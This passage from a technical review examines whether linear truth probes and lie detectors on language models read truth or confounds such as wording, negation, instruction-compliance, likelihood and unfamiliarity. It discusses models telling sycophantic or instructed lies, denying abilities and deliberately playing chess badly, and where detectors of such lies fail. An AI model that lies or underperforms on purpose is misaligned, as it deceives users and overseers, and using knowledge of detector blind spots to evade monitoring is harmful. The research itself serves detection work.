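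In the formula, this transfer shows that a is well above zero, but b could still be large. Transfer among the other four kinds is weaker evidence, because Gemini produced the false claims in all four under the same instructions, probably with the same habits of wording. Ying and colleagues also removed the directions that work on every set and found others that only the definitional, empirical and fictional sets share. These may represent a kind of truth common to the three sets, but a habit in Gemini's wording could also produce them.

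The same probes fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. The replies in this test all have the form "I believe the best answer is (A)", which leaves no room for Gemini's wording, so a probe that relied only on that wording should score near 0.5. In a comparison of two versions of Llama-70B, probes trained on FLEED reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version, before its training as a chatbot, and 0.62 in the chat version. The probes therefore learned something besides wording that also helps separate sycophantic lies from true replies, though chat training seems to make it less effective.

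The low score on "expectation-inverted" lies has to be interpreted differently, because in this set the user tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score 1. The actual score of about 0.55 is close to neither, which suggests that the instruction disrupts the probe's classification of the statement. A probe trained on this set scored 0.28 on FLEED. Reversing its output would give 0.72, so it had probably learned something about literal truth with the labels swapped. The statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, so Gemini's habits had no direct effect on the test.

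### What plots and similarities leave open

Ying and colleagues plotted activations for true and false statements and found the two mixed together. The plot shows only the directions along which the activations vary most, so it can't rule out a wording cue that distinguishes true statements from false ones. According to the caption, truth is represented in directions of lower variance, where a wording cue could also be.

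Suppose topic varies along one direction with a standard deviation of 10. A cue adds 0.5 to true statements and subtracts 0.5 from false ones along another direction, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance is 100 for topic and 0.26 for the cue. A plot of the direction with the most variance will show topic and omit the cue, although the cue separates true from false statements almost perfectly.

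Comparing the weights of two probes has a similar limit. Ying and colleagues used a version of cosine similarity that takes the spread of the test data into account:

(w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)],

where w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test statements. It predicted transfer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 (the share of the variation explained), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. But two probes that both respond to "not" will also give correlated scores. A high similarity shows that they agree, without showing what they agree on.

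Changing the model's activations can give further evidence of whether a probe learned truth or wording. Ying and colleagues added truth directions from FLEED and other datasets to layer 15 of Llama-8B while it processed questions from SimpleQA Verified. They compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. If a direction represented only "not", there is no obvious reason why adding it would make one name more likely relative to another.

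Most of the directions specific to one kind of data made the correct answer more likely relative to the incorrect one. On average, they raised the difference in log-probability by 0.05, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05. These directions seem to capture something the model uses when it answers, though the effect is small. The general direction, which best predicts truth across datasets, lowered the difference by 0.07, possibly because its training data also included sycophancy.

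### Adding "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann's negation test is older and simpler. It also tests ChatGPT's statements, because they negated the facts that ChatGPT had written for Azaria and Mitchell. They rebuilt the original probes, which were small neural networks, for LLaMA 30B, a model with 60 layers. They trained ten probes for each layer and kept the best. The table gives the percentage of statements classified correctly. "Extra training" means that the probes were also trained on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

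| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

A probe that ignored "not" completely would be wrong about a negated fact whenever it was right about the original, so it would get about 18% of negated facts right. The results in the middle column are consistent with the probes ignoring "not" in roughly two-thirds of the sentences and accounting for it in the rest.

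Even with the extra training, negated sentences made up only about 3% of a training set of more than 16,000. The set also included the affirmative version of every negated fact in the test, so a probe that had memorized "The Earth orbits the Sun" as true would tend to classify its negation as true as well. Herrmann and Levinstein later wrote that the probes "did not generalize at all" to negations even with some training on others. The probes were trained on negated statements about companies and tested on negated statements about science, so *Truth-value judgment in language models* is wrong to describe the negated test data as present in training.

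The result shows that these probes did not track truth in general. It doesn't show that they had learned which words belong together, because a probe could fail this way while reading nothing but truth. Bürger and colleagues, whom Ying and colleagues credit with explaining the failure, found two truth directions in the activations. In a simplified version, the part of an activation that depends on truth is

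t·g + t·p·r,

where p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and g and r are directions at right angles to each other. Training on affirmative sentences gives a mean difference of 2(g + r). A negated sentence then scores 2t(|g|² − |r|²), which has the wrong sign if r is longer than g. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences in training, r cancels and the probe keeps only g.

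Another of Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments is a much clearer case of a probe learning a word. They rebuilt contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes a statement and its negation, gives them scores p₊ and p₋ between 0 and 1, and tries to minimize

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

A perfect truth probe brings this loss to zero because it gives 1 to one sentence of each pair and 0 to the other. So does a probe that gives 1 to every plain sentence and 0 to every negated one. On the last layer, plain sentences scored 0.968 on average and negated ones 0.035, although only about half of the plain sentences were true, and the probe's accuracy was 55%. Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted the average activation of each group beforehand, which should have hidden the difference in grammar, but the probe still separated plain sentences from negated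 ones.

Grouping scores by a wording cue, such as "not", instead of by the true or false label can help show whether a probe learned truth or wording. This check works for any truth probe and takes almost no extra work. If false statements with "not" score much lower than equally obvious falsehoods without it, the probe probably responds to the word.

### Answers that are not lies

A probe can pass these tests and still respond to much more than falsehood. An early example is a lie detector built for Mistral-7B in 2024. It was trained on Azaria and Mitchell's facts, combined with honest and dishonest instructions like those of Zou and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote the test requests, which asked for a fact or a lie about a subject, a short story or a piece of history, or simple code or arithmetic.

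The detector separated lies from facts well, but it also flagged fiction and correct answers to the coding and arithmetic questions. It flagged a program to print "hello world" less strongly than one to print "do as i say", and a sum about dollars less strongly than the same sum about an invented currency. The detector may have learned to recognize the recall of familiar facts and to flag everything else.

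Adding pairs of stories and lies to the training data, with the stories labeled honest, stopped the detector from flagging fiction, but it still flagged code and arithmetic. The test sets were small (20 requests for fiction, for example), and the results varied by model. A detector for Phi-3 flagged neither fiction nor code, but it also missed made-up answers to unanswerable questions.

### Setting truth against a confound

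Von Klinski and colleagues built three test sets that reverse the usual correlation between truth and a suspected confound.

The likelihood set addresses the fact that chatbots tend to give true replies a higher probability than false ones. In the persona data from the same study, the true answer was more likely in 83% of pairs. To reverse this, von Klinski and colleagues wrote a quiz in which each wrong answer earns a point. The chatbot sees 16 rounds, nearly all answered wrongly, and then a question such as "Is 11 a prime number?" By then the false reply has almost all of the probability and the true one has about 1%.

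For persona belief, the system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true reply, 42, contradicts the character the model is playing.

In one item from the compliance set, the reply must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true reply, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the false reply, "[11]", follows it. Other items require round brackets, so bracket shape alone doesn't show whether a reply is true. This set has 200 true and 200 false replies, and the other two sets have 100 of each.

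Von Klinski and colleagues ran these tests on probes from earlier work, which they rebuilt for Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them, named after Marks and Bürger, were trained on template statements about cities and Spanish words, half of them negated. One used the bare statements, and the other presented them as replies to a request for a fact. The Zou and Goldowsky-Dill probes were trained on ChatGPT's science facts, preceded by instructions to be honest or dishonest. Cooney's probe is applied to the model's answer to "Did you lie?", and one by Cundy and Gleave was trained on replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt. The table gives AUROCs, with the new probe in the last row.

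| Probe | Personas, separate prompts | Personas, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger, bare | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger, chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Zou | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Cooney | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
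| Cundy and Gleave | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.070 on compliance means the false reply outranked the true one in 93% of comparisons. The bare Marks/Bürger probe is the most surprising case, because its training data contain no instructions that a statement could break. Half of its statements are negated, and the city template gave a text-only classifier almost no wording cues. A dataset can therefore pass every check on its wording and still produce a probe that follows a confound inside the model. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that chatbots learn to treat honesty as one of their instructions, so that false statements and disobedient ones produce similar activations.

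The likelihood test is easier to pass than it seems because each quiz question comes with a line stating the correct answer, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the reply matches that line. The compliance failures also vary by model. On Gemma 4 31B, the bare Marks/Bürger probe scored 0.514, which is chance rather than a reversal.

In the first persona column, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. When the same character prompt comes before both the true and the false answer, the true answer becomes the unlikely one and goes against the prompt. In that setup, the score of Goldowsky-Dill's probe dropped from 0.862 to 0.438 and that of Cooney's from 0.901 to 0.328.

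The probes could have failed only because the model would not have written the true answer after that prompt. To check, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false answer is out of place. Goldowsky-Dill's probe recovered to 0.819 and Cooney's reached 0.991. These probes therefore fail when the false answer is more likely and complies with the prompt, not merely when an answer has been inserted from another context.

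### Repairing the training data

The new probe is a logistic regression, like most of the others. Its training data include plain and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, as well as "forced-opposite" questions. For example, the system prompt might require the answer "No" to every question, and the user then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both answers, with "Yes" labeled true and "No" labeled false. The wrong answer that follows the instruction gets more than 99% of the probability the model assigns to the two answers, so the true answer in these items is both disobedient and unlikely.

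For example, an activation's first number might be 1 for a true reply and −1 for a false one, and its second might be 4 for an obedient reply and −4 for a disobedient one. If the request is to state a fact, true statements are at (1, 4) and false ones at (−1, −4). The difference between their means is (2, 8), so a true but disobedient reply at (1, −4) scores 2 − 32 = −30.

The forced-opposite questions add true replies at (1, −4) and false ones at (−1, 4). A logistic regression can now classify everything correctly only if its weight on the second number is less than a quarter of its weight on the first. A difference-of-means probe would still misclassify the disobedient true reply, scoring it about −8.7, because only a third of the items are forced-opposite and the mean difference would be (2, 2.67). That probe would need as many items where truth and compliance conflict as items where they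 agree.

Von Klinski and colleagues also changed the bare Marks/Bürger probe into theirs one step at a time:

| Version | Personas, same prompt | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements, last token | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Read at the token that ends the turn | 0.898 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| Statements presented as chat replies | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

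Most of the gain on personas came from reading a different token, with the same sentences and labels. A low score in a new setting can therefore mean that the researcher read the wrong token, so it's worth trying others before blaming the data. The forced-opposite questions account for nearly all of the gain on compliance. The last row uses only cities and Spanish words, so the chemical symbols added nothing measurable.

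The perfect score on compliance is weak evidence on its own, as the researchers acknowledge, because the training data contain the same conflict in another form. The improvement on personas is better evidence, as is the rise from 0.791 to 1.000 on persona belief, which none of the added items target.

The new probe also worked well on other models when both answers followed the same prompt, scoring 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.988 on Gemma 4 31B. It did worst on fictional characters. For a wizard from the world of Harry Potter, it scored 0.892 on Llama and only 0.693 on Gemma 3.

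Passing all three reversed tests doesn't rule out other confounds. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on them but only 0.171 on personas with the same prompt, so it must have relied on something that nobody had tested for.

### Labels that wording can't predict on its own

Instead of looking for confounds one at a time, a researcher can change the labels so that no feature of the text predicts them. Bhandari and colleagues did this with answers that small models gave to quiz questions. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to say whether that word was right:

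| | "True" added | "False" added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

With equal numbers in the four cells, neither an answer's length or style nor the added word can predict the label by itself, because the label depends on the combination of answer and added word. The same arrangement would work for generated statements.

Bhandari and colleagues compared this with the usual method, in which a probe reads the end of the answer and predicts whether it is correct. They trained both probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. The probe trained with the new labels did better in five of six comparisons. With Gemma-2-2b, its AUROC was 0.745 versus 0.654 on HaluEval and 0.653 versus 0.541 on PopQA. On TriviaQA itself, the usual method was slightly better for that model, 0.769 to 0.759. The usual probe would produce this pattern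 if it relied on cues peculiar to TriviaQA. But the two methods also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

A probe can still learn wording when the cells are balanced. If wrong answers tend to be longer, for example, the rule "short and True, or long and False" predicts the label, although neither length nor the added word does so alone. A linear probe can't combine the two unless the model's activations already do, but a neural network can. Bhandari and colleagues got their best results from small neural networks, the type of probe for which this control is weakest. Matching the lengths of correct and wrong answers first would remove the length cue, but not cues that nobody has measured.

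### Telling false from synthetic

The last confound is whether a model wrote the text. It matters when only one of the two labels includes model-written text, as in datasets where people wrote the correct answers and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones.

*Believe It or Not* examines whether any linear probe can still identify an invented fact as false after a model has been fine-tuned on documents that a language model wrote to support it. A probe that succeeded might be detecting falsehood, or it might be detecting a trace of recent training on synthetic documents.

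The researchers used synthetic documents to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They also included 20 facts that they had not implanted. For each of the 60 facts, they had true and false statements made from multiple-choice questions. They trained a probe on 59 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact.

A probe that calls a statement false whenever it resembles the synthetic documents would be right about the 20 implanted falsehoods, wrong about the 20 implanted truths, and at chance on the other 20 facts, for an expected accuracy of 50%. Without the implanted truths, it would be right about 20 facts and at chance on 20, so its expected accuracy would rise to 75% and training would reward the rule.

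With the control, the probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed the most plausible ones, including all the invented events from after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. They also missed three of the five invented events from before that date. When the researchers left out the implanted truths, the probes detected more of these earlier events, but still largely classified two of the five as true. The extra detections probably came from traces of the synthetic documents, and without the control they would have looked like evidence that the model didn't believe what it had learned.

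The control did not remove every difference in wording. The researchers examined a probe of this kind with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions that each tend to respond to a recognizable type of text. Some of the directions that mattered most to the probe responded to false claims about geography and history, as hoped. Others responded to words for what is normal or conventional and pushed a statement's score towards true. The synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages did, perhaps because the generator repeatedly presented its inventions as unexpected discoveries. The researchers suspect that the probe used this difference to separate implanted falsehoods from genuine facts.

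## When the subject model would not write the sentence or does not know the fact

A set of statements can have correct labels and neutral wording and still be a poor fit for a particular subject model, because the model may never write sentences like these or may not know the facts they state. Unlike stylistic differences between true and false statements, these problems affect both kinds of statement alike, so a text-only baseline can score exactly 50% on a dataset full of facts the model never learned.

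Unfamiliar text changes the activations that a probe has to read. Unfamiliar facts may leave nothing about truth in the activations at all.

### Sentences the subject wrote

Generators write short, complete sentences such as "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes", while a chatbot more often makes its claims in the middle of a paragraph, among hedges and pronouns. Suppose this difference adds the same vector s to every activation, and so adds w · s to every score. In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, w was (2, −1), and the average true and false sentences scored 2.5 and −2.5. An s of (1.5, 0) raises both scores by 3, to 5.5 and 0.5. The probe now classifies most sentences as true, so its accuracy falls towards 50%, but its AUROC stays the same because true sentences still score above false ones. Moving the cut-off restores the accuracy. If the new text also brings true and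 false activations closer together, the AUROC falls too, and moving the cut-off will not fix that.

Azaria and Mitchell tested their probe on text written by its subject model, OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta. They gave OPT a true statement and let it write the next sentence, always taking the most likely token. After they discarded text that made no factual claim, 245 sentences remained. Three people checked each one on the web and agreed 98% of the time. By majority vote, 48.6% were true.

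They trained the probe on all six topics of their original dataset and tested it on OPT's sentences. The table compares its accuracy on those sentences with its average accuracy on topics left out of training. For the last column, they used 30% of OPT's sentences to choose a new cut-off and tested on the rest.

| Layer | Left-out topics, accuracy (%) | OPT's sentences, accuracy (%) | OPT's sentences, AUROC | Accuracy with new cut-off (%) |
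|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2 | 55.7 | 0.661 | 65.0 |
| 20 | 71.0 | 60.3 | 0.718 | 65.9 |
| 24 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 0.744 | 69.9 |
| 28 | 65.1 | 63.6 | 0.761 | 71.3 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 61.9 | 0.759 | 70.5 |

Much of the drop in accuracy seems to come from an upward shift in the probe's scores. The probe classified about 70% of OPT's sentences as true, and the best cut-offs were between 0.81 and 0.91 instead of 0.5. With a new cut-off, layer 28 was as accurate on OPT's sentences as the best layer had been on the original topics. The figures in the last column come from only about 170 sentences, so each has a margin of error of about seven points. The best layer also changed from 20 to 28, which Azaria and Mitchell could not explain, so choosing a layer using the generated statements alone would have led to the wrong one.

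Azaria and Mitchell had expected better results, since a model's own sentences should resemble its training text. They suggest that the probe classifies any plausible statement as true, and that OPT's false statements were all plausible because OPT generated the most likely words. Some labels were also debatable. The judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" false, but Azaria and Mitchell say it is true in winter.

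### More plausible falsehoods

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated these experiments with OPT-6.7B and Llama 2-7B and got closely matching results. They objected to false statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a language model would be unlikely to write. To replace them, they used perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model rates a text:

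PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens) ),

where N is the number of tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity doesn't make a statement true. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT rated "Vaduz is a city in Belgium" about 20,000 times as probable as the true "Triesenberg is a city in Liechtenstein", presumably because Triesenberg is so rarely mentioned.

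Servedio and colleagues rebuilt the five topics that came from tables, separately for each subject model:

1. They put every possible value into a template, for example every chemical symbol into "Tantalum has the symbol …", and computed the subject's perplexity for each version.
2. They kept the fact only if the true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the subject knew it.
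3. They kept the false versions with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one.
4. They drew one of these at random, favoring those with lower perplexity.

For tantalum (Ta), the original false symbol was "Cs" and the new one for Llama was "Tm". The table shows average accuracy over the five topics at each model's best layer.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 2-7B (%) | OPT-6.7B (%) |
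|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 83.2 | 71.9 |
| Original | Rebuilt | 74.5 | 64.8 |
| Rebuilt | Rebuilt | 76.9 | 64.0 |

The probe's accuracy fell by seven to nine points when the false statements were more plausible. Training on these statements hardly helped, although the rebuilt sets had only about 1,600 statements each, compared with about 5,500 in the original topics. For Llama, accuracy fell from 92 to 89% on cities and from 79 to 58% on animals, though only 116 statements about animals remained.

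The results also show that these truth probes evidently detect more than likelihood. The rebuilt falsehoods often had lower perplexity than the truths, so a probe that relied only on likelihood should have done no better than chance.

### Text unlike anything in training

Probes may also separate true from false most easily when the sentences are tidy. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the form of statements and measured how well a probe could separate the true ones from the false. They added typos or stray punctuation, inserted negations, rearranged sentences in the style of Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models on four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's.

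Most tests of generalization train a probe on one kind of text and test it on another, so a failure could come from the probe. Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on text altered in the same way. If such a probe fails, the activations on the altered text probably carry less information about truth, at least in a form a simple classifier can use.

The researchers trained over 2,000 probes and plotted AUROC against average perplexity. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original text and fell as perplexity rose. The fitted slope was −0.43 for linear probes and −0.46 for small neural networks. It was steeper, at −0.64, when the researchers asked the model whether each statement was true. Larger models did not necessarily have flatter slopes. Among the neural-network probes trained on different models, those for Llama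 3.1 70B had the steepest decline, with a slope of −1.53, and those for Gemma-3 4B were nearly flat at −0.07.

Because a model's training data is usually secret, perplexity serves here as a proxy for how much a text differs from that data. Haller and colleagues checked this proxy with OLMo, whose training data is public. OLMo's perplexity on a statement closely tracked how often the statement's word sequences occurred in the data, and using those counts instead of perplexity led to the same conclusions.

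Two of the alterations did not fit the pattern. Translation sharply reduced the AUROC without raising perplexity. Negation changed neither, at least for the neural networks. The negation result supports a narrow reading of Levinstein and Herrmann's negation test, in which the model's activations still separated true from false but a probe trained on affirmative sentences had learned the wrong way to read them.

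Haller and colleagues found that statements were harder to classify when garbling raised their perplexity, while Servedio and colleagues' rebuilt statements were harder to classify and had lower perplexity. The two results are compatible because garbling a dataset makes its true and false statements equally strange, while the rebuilding made the false ones more plausible. Average perplexity therefore can't show whether a dataset is easy for a probe, so it helps to report perplexity separately for true and false statements.

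The alterations are more relevant to some uses of a probe than others. A probe that checks users' claims may well encounter text garbled by typing errors, but a chatbot's own answers are fluent and usually have low perplexity for the chatbot that wrote them. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alterations are unnatural, and that natural paraphrases would be a better test but are hard to produce automatically.

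### Facts the subject never learned

A generator may also have learned facts that the subject has not. Researchers often use one of the strongest available models to write the statements and a much smaller open model as the subject, because they need access to the subject's activations. An obscure fact that the generator states correctly may be missing from the subject's training data, or the subject may not have learned it from that data.

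*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat correct labels as a record of what the subject model knows. Its example is "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Researchers can label this false because Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau, but a model that never encountered Bissau has no basis for accepting or rejecting it.

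They define three cases. Let φ be a statement and K everything the model learned in training:

- φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) reaches a threshold ζ.
- φ is false for the model if P(not φ | K) reaches a threshold ξ.
- φ is neither if both probabilities fall short.

If the model gives "Bissau is in Congo" a probability of 0.4, the negation has a probability of 0.6. With both thresholds at 0.8, the statement counts as neither true nor false for the model, even though it is actually false.

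A simple calculation shows what such statements do to training. Say that the subject doesn't know a share u of the facts, and that for those facts its activations are the same on average whether a statement is true or false. The difference-of-means probe becomes

w = (1 − u) [μ(true) − μ(false)],

where the averages cover only facts that the subject knows. The direction is unchanged, but even a perfect reader of the subject's knowledge can only guess at the rest, so its accuracy is at most 1 − u/2. If u is 30%, the limit is 85%. A random label error rate of 15% would have exactly the same effects, although every label here is correct. Someone who sees 85% might wrongly conclude that the probe is poor or that the labels need checking.

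Real gaps in knowledge are more complicated. The subject model may have learned something that conflicts with the label, as in the example of the five senses. The generator might also choose famous topics for its true statements and obscure ones for its false statements. Familiarity then correlates with the label, and the probe can learn to detect familiarity instead of truth.

### A third answer

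An ordinary truth probe places every statement on a scale from false to true, so it has no separate category for statements about which the subject model knows nothing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 may mean either that the model is unsure or that the probe can't read the model.

One study tested how probes handle statements about things the model does not know, using invented cities, drugs and words. Examples include "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and a statement that a drug called Alostat treats candigemia. The study combined these with true and false statements about real things and tested probes on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

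To make the comparison fair, they added conformal prediction to the two-way probes, which uses held-out examples to decide which labels a score is compatible with. If a score was compatible with both "true" and "false", or with neither, they counted the answer as "neither". The two-way probes still often classified invented statements as true or false with high confidence. Probes trained on all three classes (true, false and neither) did much better. The best one used a separate direction for each class and also searched for the tokens that carry the information.

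The advantage of these three-way probes on invented statements is partly expected, because they were trained on examples of the third class and the two-way probes were not. The comparison also shows that a probe's high score on true and false statements does not indicate how it will treat a claim that the subject model can't assess.

Invented names are an imperfect substitute for real facts that a model has not learned, because a probe could detect that a name such as "Staakess" is a strange string of letters. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports checking invented place names against a geographical database and web searches, but claims only that the statements are deliberately unfamiliar and does not guarantee that the strings never occurred in training.

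Unfamiliarity itself seems to matter. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared invented statements with well-known fictional ones, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. They relabeled one group or the other as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many real truths it no longer classified as true. In a version without probes, they put 100 of the statements in a prompt before asking the model about a real fact.

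Across 21 models, the invented statements were generally more disruptive than the fictional ones, especially when they appeared in prompts, where models often stopped accepting more than half of the truths they had previously accepted. The retraining experiment is an extreme version of what happens when a generator's list of truths contains many facts that the subject doesn't know. The probe must learn to label activations as true even when they show no sign of recognition, and it may then misjudge facts that the subject does know.

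### Keeping only what the subject knows

Researchers usually ask the subject model about each item and keep only the items it gets right. Cooney and colleagues and von Klinski and colleagues both did this, as described earlier. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) explain in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that a probe should detect a property of the model, such as dishonesty, and that including honest mistakes would confuse them with dishonesty.

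In one task, they showed the subject an email, asked whether it was spam, and compared the logits (the model's raw scores before conversion to probabilities) for "Yes" and "No". They kept a spam email if "Yes" had the higher logit and an ordinary email if "No" did. They concede that this includes cases where the model is very unsure. For example, they would keep a spam email with a logit difference of 0.1, even though "Yes" gets only 52.5% of the probability shared between the two answers. Requiring a difference of at least 2 would raise that share to at least 88%.

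Lucky guesses also pass the filter. Suppose a set has 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, and the subject model knows nothing about 30% of them. If it guesses at random on those 600, about 300 will pass and make up 18% of the filtered set. Asking about each statement five times and keeping only those the model gets right every time reduces this to about 1%, provided that the guesses are independent.

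Filtering out statements that the subject model misjudges can create a link between unfamiliarity and falsehood. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that models asked directly about a statement tend to overuse one answer, and Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct overused "false". Suppose a dataset has 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, and the subject knows the answer for 700 of each. If it always answers "false" when it doesn't know, the filter keeps all 300 unfamiliar falsehoods and removes all 300 unfamiliar truths, however often the question is repeated. Every unfamiliar statement left is then false, whereas only half were before filtering. Keeping a fact only if the subject accepts the true statement and rejects its false partner prevents this.

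Even a filter that works perfectly leaves only easy items. A probe trained and tested on them will score well, but people would mainly want to use it on claims that the subject model may be wrong or unsure about. The filter also removes every case in which the subject's belief differs from the fact, so no one can tell from the remaining items whether the probe reads the belief or the fact.

Haller and colleagues measured part of this effect on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. When they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, the AUROC on the original text rose. But when they garbled the text, the AUROC fell about as fast for these questions (a slope of −0.67) as for the full set (−0.53). The filter had selected facts whose truth was easier to detect, but not facts that the model represented more robustly.

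A researcher can limit the drawbacks of filtering by filtering only the training set. Testing the probe on all items, and reporting results separately for those the subject model answers correctly, incorrectly and inconsistently, would show where the probe stops working.

### Training on the subject's own words

On-policy text, which the subject model produces itself, has not solved the problem in practice. It seems as if it should avoid both mismatches, because the sentences have the right style and the subject had some basis for writing them.

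Servedio and colleagues had each subject model answer every question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten times in a full sentence. GPT-4o mini marked the answers against a reference. They kept only the questions that the subject got right about half the time, which gave roughly 5,000 sentences per model. One question produced both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". When they trained probes on answers to questions from 13 of the set's 14 quiz websites and tested them on the remaining one, average accuracy was only 56 to 59% for Llama 2-7B and 56 to 58% for OPT-6.7B.

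This is a poor result for probes trained and tested on the right kind of text. But the experiment kept only the questions that the subject answered inconsistently, and a model that outputs "Arthur" half the time and "Lancelot" the other half may have no settled belief for a probe to detect. The experiment therefore avoided text that the subject wouldn't write, but used questions whose answers it may not know. The accuracy doesn't show how well probes work on answers that the subject gives consistently.

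*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports a more encouraging result with probes trained on plain statements. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer each TriviaQA question 20 times and used a probe to filter the answers. The probe accepted 80% of them. The researchers conclude that such a probe can help filter out false answers, though only 64% of the answers it accepted were correct.

A model's own mistakes also come in different kinds, and a probe may detect only some of them. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked models to complete 12,293 factual sentences. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is strongly associated with Obama, instead of "Honolulu". It might complete the same sentence about the obscure Brenda Johnston with "Portland", a guess not based on any such association.

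To tell these cases apart, they blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to the end of the sentence. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the mistake as based on an association. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 mistakes of this kind and 7,381 that were closer to blind guesses.

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of mistake, guesses and associations, from correct answers. A probe on the last token reached an AUROC of 0.93 for guesses but only 0.69 for associations. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and only secondarily whether what it recalls is true. A probe trained on a typical mixture of a model's right and wrong answers could therefore do well by learning to recognize guesses,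 which made up 84% of Llama's mistakes.

Two points qualify this conclusion. First, the researchers chose associated mistakes that depend on the name much as correct answers do, so the selection itself accounts for some of the overlap in activations. However, they found similar overlap in measurements they had not used for the selection. Second, if Llama internally tags "Obama was born in Chicago" as true, a probe that scores the sentence as true has read Llama's belief correctly. The result is therefore a bigger problem for detecting falsehoods than for reading beliefs.

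Associated mistakes made up 14% of Llama's completions for the most popular names and 1% for the least popular. When a generator writes about famous people, the subject model is therefore more likely to know the facts, but its mistakes are harder to detect.

### Lies in the subject's own words

In August 2026, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether earlier lie detectors had failed to generalize because they were trained on lies that the subject model had not told itself. They trained the Gemma-3 detectors described earlier on lies the models themselves had told, fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged.

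Fine-tuning raised the AUROC on familiar kinds of lie from 0.60 to 0.95, but on new kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mixture of lies closed the gap between familiar and new kinds. Detectors did transfer between similar settings. Training on cases where a model denied that it could draw pictures with text characters helped detect models that deliberately played chess badly, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

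So on-policy data was not enough. Hopkins and colleagues did not train a matching detector on lies from another source, so their experiment can't show whether the on-policy data helped. Noise in their labels may also explain some of the gap.

These detectors were fine-tuned models, not probes. Fine-tuning changes how a model processes the conversation and trains it to produce an answer about itself, while a probe reads fixed activations. A probe might find the cause of a lie in the activations at an earlier layer or token even when the model can't report that cause. Hopkins and colleagues did not test such methods and leave open whether they would do better.

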